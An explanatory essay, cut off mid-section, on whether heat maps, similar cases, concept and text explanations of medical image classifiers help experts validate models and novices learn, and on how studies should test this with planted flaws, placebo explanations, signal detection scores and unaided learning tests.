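# Do explanations of medical image classifiers help experts validate them and novices learn from them?

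## The two claims and the explanations they concern

An image classifier is a computer model, usually a neural network, that assigns images to categories. It might label a photograph of a mole "melanoma" or "benign", or assign an image of bowel tissue to a stage of cancer. The classifier alone gives no reason for its answer, so researchers have built methods that add something to convey why the model gave it, such as a coloured overlay, a similar image or a few sentences of text. Any such addition counts here as an explanation. In medicine, explanations are supposed to help experts, who are already trained in the diagnostic task, judge whether a model is sound. They are also supposed to teach novices, who are still learning the task, to read the images. In *Human-Centered Explanations*, Finzel (2024) identified a research gap, the lack of "empirical evidence that demonstrates the usefulness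 of explanations for experts and novices" in medical and clinical decision making. She also found a lack of benchmarks and metrics suited to the people and the work concerned.

Her article, published under "Project Reports" in the journal *KI – Künstliche Intelligenz*, looks back on a three-year project called the Transparent Medical Expert Companion. The project had two intended uses. The first, in digital pathology, was a classifier for microscope images of the human intestine, meant to help detect and stage colon cancer. The second was recognising pain from the facial expressions of patients who cannot report it themselves. Finzel reviews the explanation methods that the project used or developed and says for most of them whether experts or novices would benefit. She bases this on her own judgement and does not test it on either group.

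Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wrote that a human expert could "intuitively" verify a classification from a heat map, an overlay that marks the image regions that most influenced it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wrote that the purpose of explanations depends on how well the model performs. In their view, explanations should establish appropriate trust when a model is about as good as people. When it is much better, the goal is "machine teaching", in which the machine teaches a person to make better decisions.

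### Experts, novices and lay people

According to Finzel, experts usually look for structures that agree with what they already know. She calls this validation by recognition and thinks that a highlighted region, or a summary they can verify, may be enough for it. Novices have to find out which structures mark a class in the first place, so they need the relevant aspects broken down in much more detail. (She allows that experts may need the detail too when a case is complicated or unclear.)

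Finzel bases this on psychological research into expertise and memory. According to research on expertise, experts store knowledge in schemata, or "chunks", which help them identify what matters in new material and recall it efficiently, although they initially spend longer than novices working out what the problem is. Research on memory finds that people recognise items more easily than they recall them because recognition supplies cues, and that recall approaches the level of recognition when people have more cues. Finzel infers that fuller explanations aid understanding because readers have to retrieve less from memory, and that experts can manage with less full ones.

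This inference is reasonable, but it goes well beyond the memory findings, which concern whether people can retrieve things they have met before. A pathologist who recognises tumour tissue under a highlight has retrieved something she knew, but findings about memory can't establish whether the classifier relied on that tissue. A novice has less to retrieve, and an explanation full of cues could make the task easier while it is on the screen without improving performance on a later unaided test, taken without the model or its explanations.

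Finzel also distinguishes novices from lay people. Both need information before they can decide well, but only the novice aims to become competent. A patient who consents to an operation should know its possible consequences but does not need to know how the surgeon performs it. The distinction matters because volunteers from the general public are easier to recruit than trainees. If such volunteers sort moles better with a model's help, the result is some evidence that the model assists them but very little evidence that they learn from it. Expertise also depends on the task. A radiologist, for example, is not an expert when the image is a photograph of skin.

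### From pixels to a prediction

An image enters a neural network as a list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. The network is made up of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the result through a fixed function to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each class, which software usually converts into a percentage and displays as the model's confidence. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels on a large collection of images.

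Selvaraju and colleagues designed their method for convolutional networks, in which many layers produce feature maps. Each feature map is a small grid of values that records where a certain pattern occurs in the image. Deeper layers respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects. No one programs in a rule that melanomas have ragged borders. The network may learn an equivalent rule, or it may learn a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training images but has no medical bearing on it.

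One photograph can be used to compare the kinds of explanation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a dysplastic nevus, an atypical but benign mole, that the study's classifier labelled a melanoma. Without an explanation, the user would see only the word "melanoma" and a confidence value. Of the displays described below, only the text is real. The others illustrate what each method could add.

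### What each kind of explanation displays

**Heat maps.** Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps still keep the layout of the image. Let y be the score for melanoma and Aₖ one of the feature maps. For every position in the map the method computes the gradient, that is, how much y would rise if the value at that position rose slightly. Averaging over the Z positions gives one weight per map:

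αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

The method then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets every negative value to zero (the operation called ReLU):

heat map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

The remaining values mark the places where patterns raise the melanoma score. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in Selvaraju and colleagues' example networks, and software stretches it over the whole photograph. It might appear as a soft red patch over one dark edge of the mole. The viewer can see where the evidence was, but not whether the colour, the outline or something beside the edge counted. Selvaraju and colleagues point out the same limit with a picture of a cat, where the map easily locates the animal but its resolution leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat".

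Layer-wise relevance propagation produces a finer picture by passing the final score back through the network to the pixels. It divides each neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 3 and its inputs contributed 4, 3 and −1, they receive 2, 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 3. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current flowing into a node equals the current flowing out. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applied the method to tissue images, shows positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue. On the mole, one might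 see red specks along the dark edge and blue ones in an evenly coloured centre.

Bach and colleagues stress that many different decompositions keep the total constant and that some of them are meaningless. They construct one in which every pixel takes the sign of the overall prediction, so no part of a mole labelled melanoma could count as evidence against melanoma. The heatmap therefore depends on the choice of propagation rule.

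Heat maps also all share a limitation that Finzel describes, which is that highlighting cannot show that something is absent or how two areas relate. Asymmetry, the first thing physicians look for in a suspected melanoma, is a relation between two halves of a mole. A heat map can colour both halves red without showing that they differ.

**Similar cases and prototypes.** Similar-case retrieval shows stored images that resemble the new one. In the version that Xu and colleagues used, all of these images carry the predicted label, so the misread mole would appear with a row of melanomas. They are genuine melanomas, but they don't show that this mole is one. A prototype is a typical example of a class, such as a textbook melanoma. Finzel considers prototypes especially suitable where it is hard to generalise from the data, and gives skin diseases as an example.

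**Concepts.** These explanations use physicians' own terms. For melanoma, these are the ABCD criteria: asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, and a diameter larger than a pencil eraser's. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) describes a system that measures the first three and has a language model write a report. *SketchXplain* (2026) turns the criteria into sketches for non-specialists. For the mole, the explanation might read "asymmetry: high" and "border: irregular". This partly answers Finzel's complaint that highlighted pixels lack meaning, which she thinks is an especially serious problem for novices. But a system can measure a border correctly and report the value even if its prediction did not depend on it.

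**Contrastive explanations** show what separates the predicted class from another. One form is the near miss, a case that closely resembles the new one but falls in the other class. For the mole, this would be the most similar image that the classifier calls benign, perhaps one with a smoother edge. Another form, the counterfactual, shows what change would alter the prediction, such as lightening the mole's dark edge. In Finzel's project, the classes were pain and disgust, which look similar on a face. She reports that artificially generated contrasts may be unrealistic when data are sparse, while contrasts picked from real data may differ from the case in more ways than necessary. The extra differences make it harder for a learner to tell which one matters.

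**Text.** Xu and colleagues had GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, write reasons for each prediction. For the benign mole, it wrote, among other things, that "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A different network had made the prediction, so GPT-4V was justifying an existing result, and its explanation may not correspond to anything the classifier computed.

### Checking a model and checking a case

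*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use. The corresponding tasks are case checking and model validation. Their results can differ. For example, a classifier might learn to associate the purple ink of a surgeon's pen with malignancy. It would correctly classify a melanoma with ink around it, and a physician checking the case would rightly agree, but the model would still be unsound. Conversely, a sound model will misread some moles, and catching one of those errors is no reason to discard it. The ink example is realistic. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) added blue and purple dots to images of neutral skin to test whether a model that classified skin lesions was using such markings as a shortcut.

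Test accuracy can miss a fault of this kind, because the test images often come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a data set in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model could score well on it and be useless on other data, and they argue that an explanation listing the number among the reasons would expose the fault. This is the best argument for the claim about experts, because it shows how explanations could reveal faults that test accuracy misses.

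A single explained case is not enough to validate a model, however. Ribeiro and colleagues note that an explanation can be right about the model's behaviour around one image but misleading about its behaviour in general, so they propose showing a selection of representative cases. Medicine also uses "validation" in a stricter sense, to mean testing a model on data from other hospitals and on future patients. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (2024) warns of a tension between the eagerness to deploy AI and the time such tests take. Examining explanations can suggest to an expert where a model will fail, but it does not measure how often the model is wrong.

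If physicians make more correct diagnoses with explanations than without, they have become better at checking individual cases. But the claim that explanations help experts validate a classifier needs a study in which the experts judge the classifier itself.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computed. (Finzel also uses the word for a model's agreement with medical knowledge.) Ribeiro and colleagues ask at least for local faithfulness, which means that the explanation must match how the model behaves on inputs close to the one being explained. LIME, their method based on this definition, greys out patches of the image in many random combinations, records how the prediction changes and fits a weighted sum to the results. The method can still fail, and they give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs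 "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain. A colour cast in skin photographs might cause the same difficulty.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and it is a poor guide to faithfulness. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, a trade press article, notes that some heat maps look much the same whether the network is trained or has random weights. Such a map can neatly cover a mole yet carry no information about what the network learned. People and networks also may not need the same parts of an image. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2024), both classified image segments, and their performance diverged on the segments that people had selected.

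Validation by recognition is difficult because recognition shows only that an explanation is plausible, meaning that it agrees with the expert's judgment. If the explanation is faithful to the model, agreement is some evidence in the model's favor and disagreement is a useful warning. If the explanation is unfaithful, the expert may approve a bad model because its heat map looks medically plausible, or reject a good one because the method that drew the map is faulty.

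Novices, by contrast, need an explanation that is true of the disease and of the image in front of them. A text that had no part in the prediction could in principle provide one. A perfectly faithful explanation of a model that relies on pen marks would teach novices to look for pen marks. The sentence about the mismatched halves shows how an explanation can also mislead them by using asymmetry, a genuine criterion, to support a false diagnosis. A student who learned from it would know the right rule but have a wrong idea of what asymmetry looks like on skin.

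Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong, so it can be detected only in cases where the model errs. Xu and colleagues suggest that lay people use an explanation to form a belief, whereas physicians use it to check a hypothesis they already have. Xu repeats the point in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news report by Zewe, saying that clinicians catch a bad explanation, while a confident rationale can lead non-experts towards the wrong answer. This is their interpretation of how accuracy changed in the two groups, and they did not observe how either group reasoned. If it is right, novices would need the knowledge they hope to gain from an explanation to recognise when it is bad.

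## What a study of expert validation must show

An expert who judges a classifier can make two mistakes. She can approve an unsound model, or she can reject a sound one. If explanations help experts validate models, experts should make fewer of these mistakes with explanations than without them. To find out, researchers have to know the right verdict on every model, and they have to know what the experts would have decided if nobody had explained anything.

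Research on medical explanations seldom gets this far. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, reviewed the records of 387 original studies and found only 17 that reported testing their explanations in any way. Ten of the 17 relied on assessments by experts or other readers, four measured faithfulness or stability numerically, and three looked at clinical usefulness. In another 280 studies, the researchers displayed an explanation and the reviewers could identify no test of it. (The reviewers worked mainly from titles, abstracts and index terms, so some of the full papers may contain tests that they missed.)

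### The level of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do.

- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a score that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features it uses.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation puts people, often lay people, to work on a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, or look at an input with its explanation and predict what the model will answer.
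- **Application-grounded** evaluation has experts do the real task, or a shortened version of it, and measures how well they do it, for example how many errors they find.

Doshi-Velez and Kim say that the evaluation should match the claim. The claim that explanations help experts validate classifiers is about an application, so it needs application-grounded evidence, which comes from experts doing the real task. Their medical example is doctors performing diagnoses, which is the right task for studying how experts check individual cases. For model validation, the real task is to examine the model's behaviour over a set of images and judge the model.

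The time experts have is also part of the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect people to need different explanations at a bedside, where they must decide quickly, than in scientific work, where they may have hours. Approving a classifier for a hospital is closer to the scientific case, so an experiment that allows two minutes per model may not match any task experts do in practice.

Cheaper levels of evaluation can still help researchers decide what to test on experts. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a machine-learning model, which they call an agent, on the same information that participants in a planned study would see, then check whether it can learn to give the right answers. In one task, the agent had to decide whether a model's training data contained a systematic error. If the agent can't tell from the explanations,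 experts probably can't either, and researchers needn't recruit them. An agent's success is weaker evidence that experts would succeed, because the agent has none of the biases that affect people's judgement. Chen and colleagues warn against treating its accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy.

### Models with known flaws

Nobody knows for certain whether a classifier already used in a hospital is sound, so researchers can't mark an expert's verdict on it as right or wrong. They have to build flawed models on purpose. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe a way to do this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one experiment, a network estimates the age of a child's bones from hand X-rays. They added a hospital's tag to the training images in the pre-puberty class and to no others. A network trained on these images can do well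 by detecting the tag.

To check that a network had in fact taken the shortcut, they took images without the tag that the network assigned to some other class, added the tag and counted how many of them the network now called pre-puberty:

spurious score = P(network answers "pre-puberty" with the tag, given that it answered something else without it)

They counted a network as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as sound only if its score was below 0.1 for every class and for all three planted signals. The other two signals were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The wide gap between the thresholds is sensible because, if a network scored 0.5, an expert who approved it and an expert who rejected it could both defend their verdicts.

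The experts must not know what the flaw is. Adebayo and colleagues chose at random which participants to tell about possible spurious signals. The participants who weren't told are closer to the situation in a hospital. An expert who already suspects the tag has a much easier job and hardly needs an explanation, because anyone who can edit images and run the model can test for the tag by computing the spurious score. Explanations would be most valuable for flaws that no one has thought of, and an experiment can measure that value only if it keeps the flaw hidden.

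A study that hides a flaw in a model must also choose which images to show. If none of them has the tag, the heat maps can't mark it, and the flawed model may look normal. If all of them have it, the flaw is easier to spot than it would be in practice. The fairest choice is probably the mix of images a hospital would have when evaluating the model.

A flawed model in a validation study should also be about as accurate on the displayed images as the sound ones, because a shortcut can leave the answers mostly right. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) showed 54 people several classifiers of dog breeds. One had lost the trained weights of its top layer, so it named the wrong breeds. Participants rejected it because of those errors and rarely because of the heat maps, so a flaw like this tests whether people notice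 wrong answers.

The study must include sound models, since otherwise an expert who rejects every model gets a perfect score. Some of the images shown with the sound models should also carry the tag, because a heat map may mark the tag even when the network ignores it, and an expert who trusted the map would then reject a good model. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) measure this risk computationally by comparing the explanations of a sound and a flawed network for the same tagged images. The more alike the explanations are, the greater the risk of a false alarm.

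Finally, the judges have to be experts in the medical task. The 200 participants in the 2022 experiment judged classifiers of dog breeds, and about half had trained a machine-learning model before. Almost anyone knows that the scenery behind a dog has no bearing on its breed, but it takes a radiologist to tell whether a bright patch at the edge of a lung matters or just results from how the patient lay. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise.

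### What the explanation has to beat

An expert with an explanation also has the image, the prediction and her own knowledge, and these may be enough to find the flaw. A prediction-only condition measures how well experts do without explanations. Experts in this group see the same models, images and predictions as the others. Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 experiment had no such group. Its participants all saw heat maps, so the results can rank three heat-map methods but can't show whether any of them was better than no explanation. The 2022 experiment added a prediction-only group.

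Even a difference from the prediction-only condition could come from the mere presence of an explanation. A coloured overlay may make people look longer at the image, or make the software seem more open and so more trustworthy. Researchers can control for this with a placebo, as in drug trials. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but carries no information about the prediction beside it. It might be a random heat map, or a real explanation from a different image or model.

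*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most user studies compare explanations with no explanation, and it discusses placebo explanations as a better baseline. It cites an experiment in which people complied more readily with a request that came with a justification, even a meaningless one. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) still described placebo explanations as relatively little used. One study it reviews found that they strongly increased people's agreement with a classifier, and another found that they could create misplaced trust.

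*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a study from outside medicine in which participants judged how large a model's error was. All of them saw the input features, numerical attributions and performance metrics. One group saw nothing more, a second also read a text about the case they were judging, and a third read a placebo, which was a text about a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% without a text, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo, and chance could easily produce differences of this size. Average confidence was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo, though the placebo's increase fell just short of statistical significance. Without the placebo group, readers might have credited the extra confidence to the content of the texts.

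For model validation, the most informative placebo is an explanation from another model. The researchers shuffle the explanations so that each classifier appears with heat maps that a different network produced for the same images. These heat maps look normal but can't help anyone tell the flawed networks from the sound ones. The shuffling has to be random, because if every flawed network appeared with a sound network's heat maps, the placebo would mislead people and a real explanation would look good just by comparison.

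A study must also compare explanations with ordinary validation. Hospitals can already measure how often a model errs and break the figure down by subgroup, such as scanner, sex, age or skin colour. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. If fractures were more common among patients imaged on scanner A, the network would tend to report fractures in healthy patients from scanner A and miss real ones from scanner B. A table of both kinds of error for each scanner could reveal this, and an expert could read it in a minute.

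Such a table works only for attributes that someone has recorded. Hospital databases are unlikely to record blurred backgrounds, for example, so explanations could in principle do better there. To measure how much explanations add to the checks a hospital can already make, a study should give one group of experts the subgroup table instead of the explanations, and ideally give another group both. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend using explanations written by people as a baseline, which would give some idea of how much any explanation could help with the task.

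### Suspicion and discernment

Once the experts have given their verdicts, the researchers need a way to score them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a framework for people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily she reports one of them. It fits verdicts on whole models just as well. Treat a flaw as the signal and a rejection as the report. Then:

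hit rate = flawed models rejected / all flawed models

false-alarm rate = sound models rejected / all sound models

The theory assumes that every model leaves the expert with some impression of how wrong it seems. Flawed models seem worse on average, but the impressions vary, so those for sound models and those for flawed models form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The expert rejects whatever lies beyond a threshold of her own. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"), and researchers can work it out from the two rates:

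d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. An expert who rejects flawed and sound models equally often has a d′ of 0. If she lowers her threshold, she rejects more models of both kinds and d′ stays the same. A second quantity, the response bias c, captures the position of the threshold. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the standard formula:

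c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

With rejection as the report, a positive c means that the expert is reluctant to reject and a negative c that she rejects readily. (Berger and colleagues study people who take advice from an AI system, so in their paper a hit is the acceptance of correct advice.)

Now suppose that a study produces these results:

| | Prediction only | With explanation |
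|---|---|---|
| Flawed models rejected (hits) | 50% | 70% |
| Sound models rejected (false alarms) | 20% | 37% |
| d′ | 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84 | 0.52 − (−0.33) = 0.86 |
| c | 0.42 | −0.10 |

The explanations raised detection of flawed models from 50% to 70%, but d′ stayed near 0.85. They made the experts more suspicious of every model and hardly any better at telling flawed models from sound ones. A researcher who had tested only flawed models would see only the higher detection rate and could mistake it for success. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 20%, d′ would have risen to 1.37, which would have supported the claim that explanations help experts validate models.

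Suspicion may still be worthwhile, since accepting a flawed model can do more harm than rejecting a sound one. But a hospital could make its experts suspicious without explanations by telling them to reject a model when in doubt. The number of sound models rejected for each additional flawed one caught depends on how common flawed models are. Suppose 10 models in every 100 are flawed. Without explanations, the experts in the example would reject 5 flawed models and 18 sound ones. With explanations, they would reject 7 flawed models and 33 sound ones, or more than seven additional sound models for each additional flawed one.

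In a small study, an expert who judges six flawed models may well reject all six, and z is infinite at a hit rate of 100%. The usual remedy is to add half a hit and one trial, so that six out of six becomes 6.5/7, or 93%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction when measuring how well people tell AI from human conversation partners. With only six flawed models, though, d′ depends noticeably on the correction.

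### When experts check single cases

Case checking needs a different sum, because here the expert gives a diagnosis and the model is right most of the time. Let p be the model's accuracy. Suppose that with predictions alone a reader is correct on a share A of the images that the model gets right and on a share B of those it gets wrong. Her overall accuracy is

pA + (1 − p)B

Now add an explanation. It may make her readier to follow the model, which raises her accuracy by some gain g where the model is right and lowers it by some loss l where the model is wrong. Her accuracy becomes

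p(A + g) + (1 − p)(B − l)

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves the net effect of the explanation:

net effect = p·g − (1 − p)·l

Suppose a model is right on 90% of images, and when a reader sees its explanations, her accuracy rises from 90% to 94% on those images but falls from 60% to 40% on the rest. Her average accuracy improves by 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 percentage points. But in 1,000 images the model makes 100 errors, and she now corrects 40 of them instead of 60. If the explanations were meant to help her catch the model's errors, they have failed, even though her average accuracy rose because those errors are rare.

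Average accuracy rises whenever l is smaller than g × p/(1 − p), so the more accurate the model, the larger the loss can be before the average drops. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the loss can be almost nine times the gain. The average also depends on which images the researchers choose, and they might include extra model errors to have enough to study. If the model were wrong on half the test images, the same reader's net effect would be 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 20 = −8 points. (Readers might also become more careful with a model that errs so often, which could change g and l.) A study should therefore report g and l separately, along with p.

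Berger and colleagues provide real figures, although they compare two ways of working with an AI system, not explained with unexplained predictions. In one, a person receives the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, the person and the AI judge independently, and a second person breaks any tie. Over ten data sets, four of them medical, the AI was right 77% of the time. The tie-break method was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the advice method when the AI was right and 11.89 points less accurate when it was wrong. The formula gives 0.77 × 10.4 − 0.23 × 11.89, or about 5.3 points in favour of the tie-break. (Their direct estimate, from a separate statistical model, is 4.45 points.) Yet when the first person was right and the AI wrong, the final answer was correct in only 47% of cases with the tie-break, against 80% with advice.

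Researchers who want to measure over-reliance also need to know what the reader thought before she saw the model's output. If she had already made the same mistake as the model, her wrong answer is not evidence that she followed it. Berger and colleagues therefore calculate reliance only from cases in which the person's first judgement and the advice disagreed. However, people who have committed to a first answer may be less willing to change it than they would be in a clinic.

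### Readers, images and models as samples

No hospital cares how five particular radiologists did on 200 particular images. The researchers want to draw a conclusion about radiologists and images in general, so both are samples, and each adds its own uncertainty. Suppose that every reader reads every image with and without explanations. With R readers and C images, the variance of the average effect is roughly

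σ²(readers)/R + σ²(images)/C + σ²(rest)/(R × C)

where σ²(readers) is how much the benefit of explanations really differs from one reader to another, σ²(images) is how much it differs between images, and the last term covers everything else. More images shrink the second and third terms, but they leave the first one untouched.

Five readers are therefore very few. If the benefit varies between readers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% margin of error from the choice of readers alone is about 12 points in either direction, even with unlimited images. With 20 readers it falls to about 5 points. Five readers and 200 images yield 1,000 answers per condition, and an analysis that wrongly treats these as independent, with accuracy around 70%, gives a margin of only 4 points. An average improvement of 6 points would then seem reliable, even though five different radiologists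 could easily have got worse.

Simply counting how many readers improved leads to the same conclusion. If explanations had no effect and each reader were equally likely to improve or decline, five readers would all improve or all decline in 1 in 16 such studies, on average. That is about 6%, so even a unanimous result would not reach the conventional 5% significance level.

Berger and colleagues' data sets are lopsided in both directions. One of their colonoscopy sets has 10 expert readers and 504 lesions, while one of the skin-cancer sets has 20 dermatologists and only 24 images. A second skin-cancer experiment spread 196 lesions over more than 100 clinicians, each of whom saw about 14, which is a good way to sample both without exhausting anyone. The analysis also has to match the design. Berger and colleagues averaged over people and treated the cases as the sample in their main comparison,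 but treated the people as the sample in their comparison by skill. A study of explanations needs to treat both people and cases as samples in the same analysis.

A study of model validation needs a sample of models as well as samples of experts and images. As Chen and colleagues point out, the right answer to a question about a whole model is the same for every image shown. An experiment with one flawed and one sound classifier therefore has a sample of two models, even if 50 experts look at 1,000 images each. The flaws also need to vary, because an expert who can spot a hospital tag in a heat map may be unable to spot a blurred background, which has no outline.

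Experts also can't judge the same model twice, because someone who found a flaw using an explanation will still know about it without one. Researchers could instead rotate the models between conditions. With twelve classifiers, six of them flawed, each expert might see four with real explanations, four with placebos and four with predictions only, and the next expert would get a different allocation. At half an hour per model, this would take six hours per expert and 120 hours for twenty experts, not counting any test of the subgroup tables.

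## What a study of novice learning must show

If explanations teach novices, the benefit should last after the model is removed and exceed what the novices would have gained from studying the same images without explanations. The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a similar standard for machine learning in 1988. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues turned it into a definition that experimenters can apply.

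### Michie's criterion

Michie distinguished three levels of machine learning. At the weak level, a system predicts better as it receives more data. At the strong level, it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as a list of rules. At the ultra-strong level, it also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than she would have by studying the training data alone. The ultra-strong criterion "turns explanation into an empirical question" (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). A developer has to test people to find out whether a system meets it, because looking at the explanations isn't enough.

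Muggleton and colleagues define two averages:

C(S, E) = mean accuracy on new material among people from population S who have briefly studied the examples E

C(S, M(E)) = mean accuracy on new material among people from S who have briefly studied M(E), the rules that the program M learned from E

A program meets the criterion if the second average is higher than the first.

To test this, they invented a chemistry in which some reactions were "exothermic" according to a hidden rule with the same structure as the definition of a grandparent. They randomly divided 43 cognitive science students into two groups. The 22 students in one group studied examples, and the researchers asked them to write down the rule, though only 13 tried. All 22 answered seven questions about new cases, read the rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples, and then took a second test of the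 same form. The other 21 students did an unrelated task instead, to equalise time and effort, before reading the rules.

Only one student worked out the rule from the examples. Without that student, the first group averaged 1.76 out of 7 from the examples alone and 5.24 after reading the rules. The second group averaged 4.33. Comparing 1.76 with 4.33 is cleaner than comparing it with 5.24, because both are first-test averages from random groups. Leaving out the best student from one group is questionable, but including that perfect score would raise 1.76 only to about 2.0.

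The result holds for the population S, and these students had a good background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in. Someone who couldn't read Prolog might have gained nothing. A medical study therefore needs novices in Finzel's sense who know the anatomy and vocabulary that medical trainees know.

### From rules to images

A neural network stores what it has learned as weights, which are not symbolic rules, so on a strict reading an ordinary image classifier fails Michie's strong criterion and can't reach the ultra-strong one. Later versions of the definition are less strict. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the "explanatory effect" as the difference between the two averages, and call an explanation beneficial if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative. Ai, Langer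 and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, place no limit on the form of the machine's output, which can include text and pictures. For a classifier of moles, the definition becomes:

explanatory effect = mean unaided score after studying images with labels and explanations − mean unaided score after studying the same images with labels only

Images make the experiment harder in two ways. Metagol's rules covered every case in the invented chemistry, whereas a heat map or a similar case explains only the prediction for one image, so the novice has to work out for herself what forty heat maps have in common. The control group will probably also do better than Muggleton and colleagues' students did, because people can learn a good deal about what melanomas look like from labelled photographs, which leaves less room for an explanation to help.

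Explanations also take time to read. If both groups see forty images, the group with explanations will probably spend longer on them, and the extra time could account for a gain. If both groups have forty minutes, the group with explanations will see fewer images. Limiting the time is closer to the choice a medical school faces, since its students' hours are limited.

An explanation can also make learning worse. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) sets out a conjecture called the cognitive window. It predicts harm when learning from an explanation means searching through more possibilities than working memory can manage. It predicts no benefit when applying the lesson takes as much mental effort as solving the problem without it. In Ai and colleagues' 2020 experiments with a board game, people who studied rules outside this window did worse than people who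 taught themselves. A study of medical explanations should therefore use a two-sided test, which can detect harm as well as benefit. Researchers also can't rely on ratings of an explanation's quality, because in the 2025 study, language models used as judges preferred long explanations that taught people no more than self-study did.

### Three tests of learning

The basic measure is an **unaided test on new images**. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, show how to separate learning from assistance. They randomly assigned 336 medical trainees, all new to radiological diagnosis, to four groups of 84. One group had an AI system's help while learning to judge lung nodules on CT scans, another had it during a test on 30 further scans, a third had it both times and the fourth never had it. The group helped only during training took the test unaided, so comparing its results with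 those of the group that never had help measures learning. Comparing the group helped only during the test with the group that never had help measures assistance.

The test images should come from patients the learners have not seen. The final test in Ai and colleagues' board-game experiment reused the positions from the first test, rotated and flipped. That is reasonable for a game, where the player still has to find the move, but a learner might recognise a flipped photograph of a mole and remember its label.

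The correct answers used to score novices must come from somewhere other than the model. He and colleagues counted a nodule as malignant if examination of the tissue after surgery had confirmed it, and as benign if it had not changed significantly over three years. If they had used the AI system's classifications as the answers, a trainee who had learned its mistakes would have scored well. Their system misclassified 5 of the 30 scans. Images that the model misclassifies are useful in an unaided test because they can show whether people who trained with it now make the same errors. Researchers should also report d′ for the learners, since training may only have made them more likely to answer "malignant".

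A **delayed test** shows whether the learning lasts. Muggleton and colleagues' experiment took about 20 minutes, so their students had to remember the rules for a few minutes at most. In their earlier experiment, on family relations, participants did not have to remember the rules even that long, because they saw them again beside the first question. The experiments by He and colleagues also covered a limited period, as they acknowledge. Radiology trainees need to recognise a malignant nodule months after the lesson, and the method that produces the best score on the day may not do so later.

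A delayed test needs a new set of images, or learners may remember the answers from the first test. Researchers can prepare two sets and reverse their order for half the learners in each group, so that a difference in difficulty doesn't look like forgetting. They also have to follow up with learners who don't return. If those who found the explanations confusing drop out, the results will make the explanations look better than they were.

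The third measure is a **test on images from another source**, such as a different hospital, scanner or group of patients. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) describes how networks that rely on shortcuts do well on standard benchmarks but badly on data from other sources. People may have the same weakness. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) assumes that humans also learn shortcuts, though probably different ones, and repeats a comparison with students who study superficially for an exam. A trainee who has learned how melanomas look under one clinic's camera may do well on that clinic's photographs but poorly on other clinics'.

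### Comparison groups

A model's prediction, its confidence and its explanation usually appear together, and a trial that gives one group all three and another group none can't tell which of them helped. Separating them takes four groups, all of which study the same images with the correct diagnoses:

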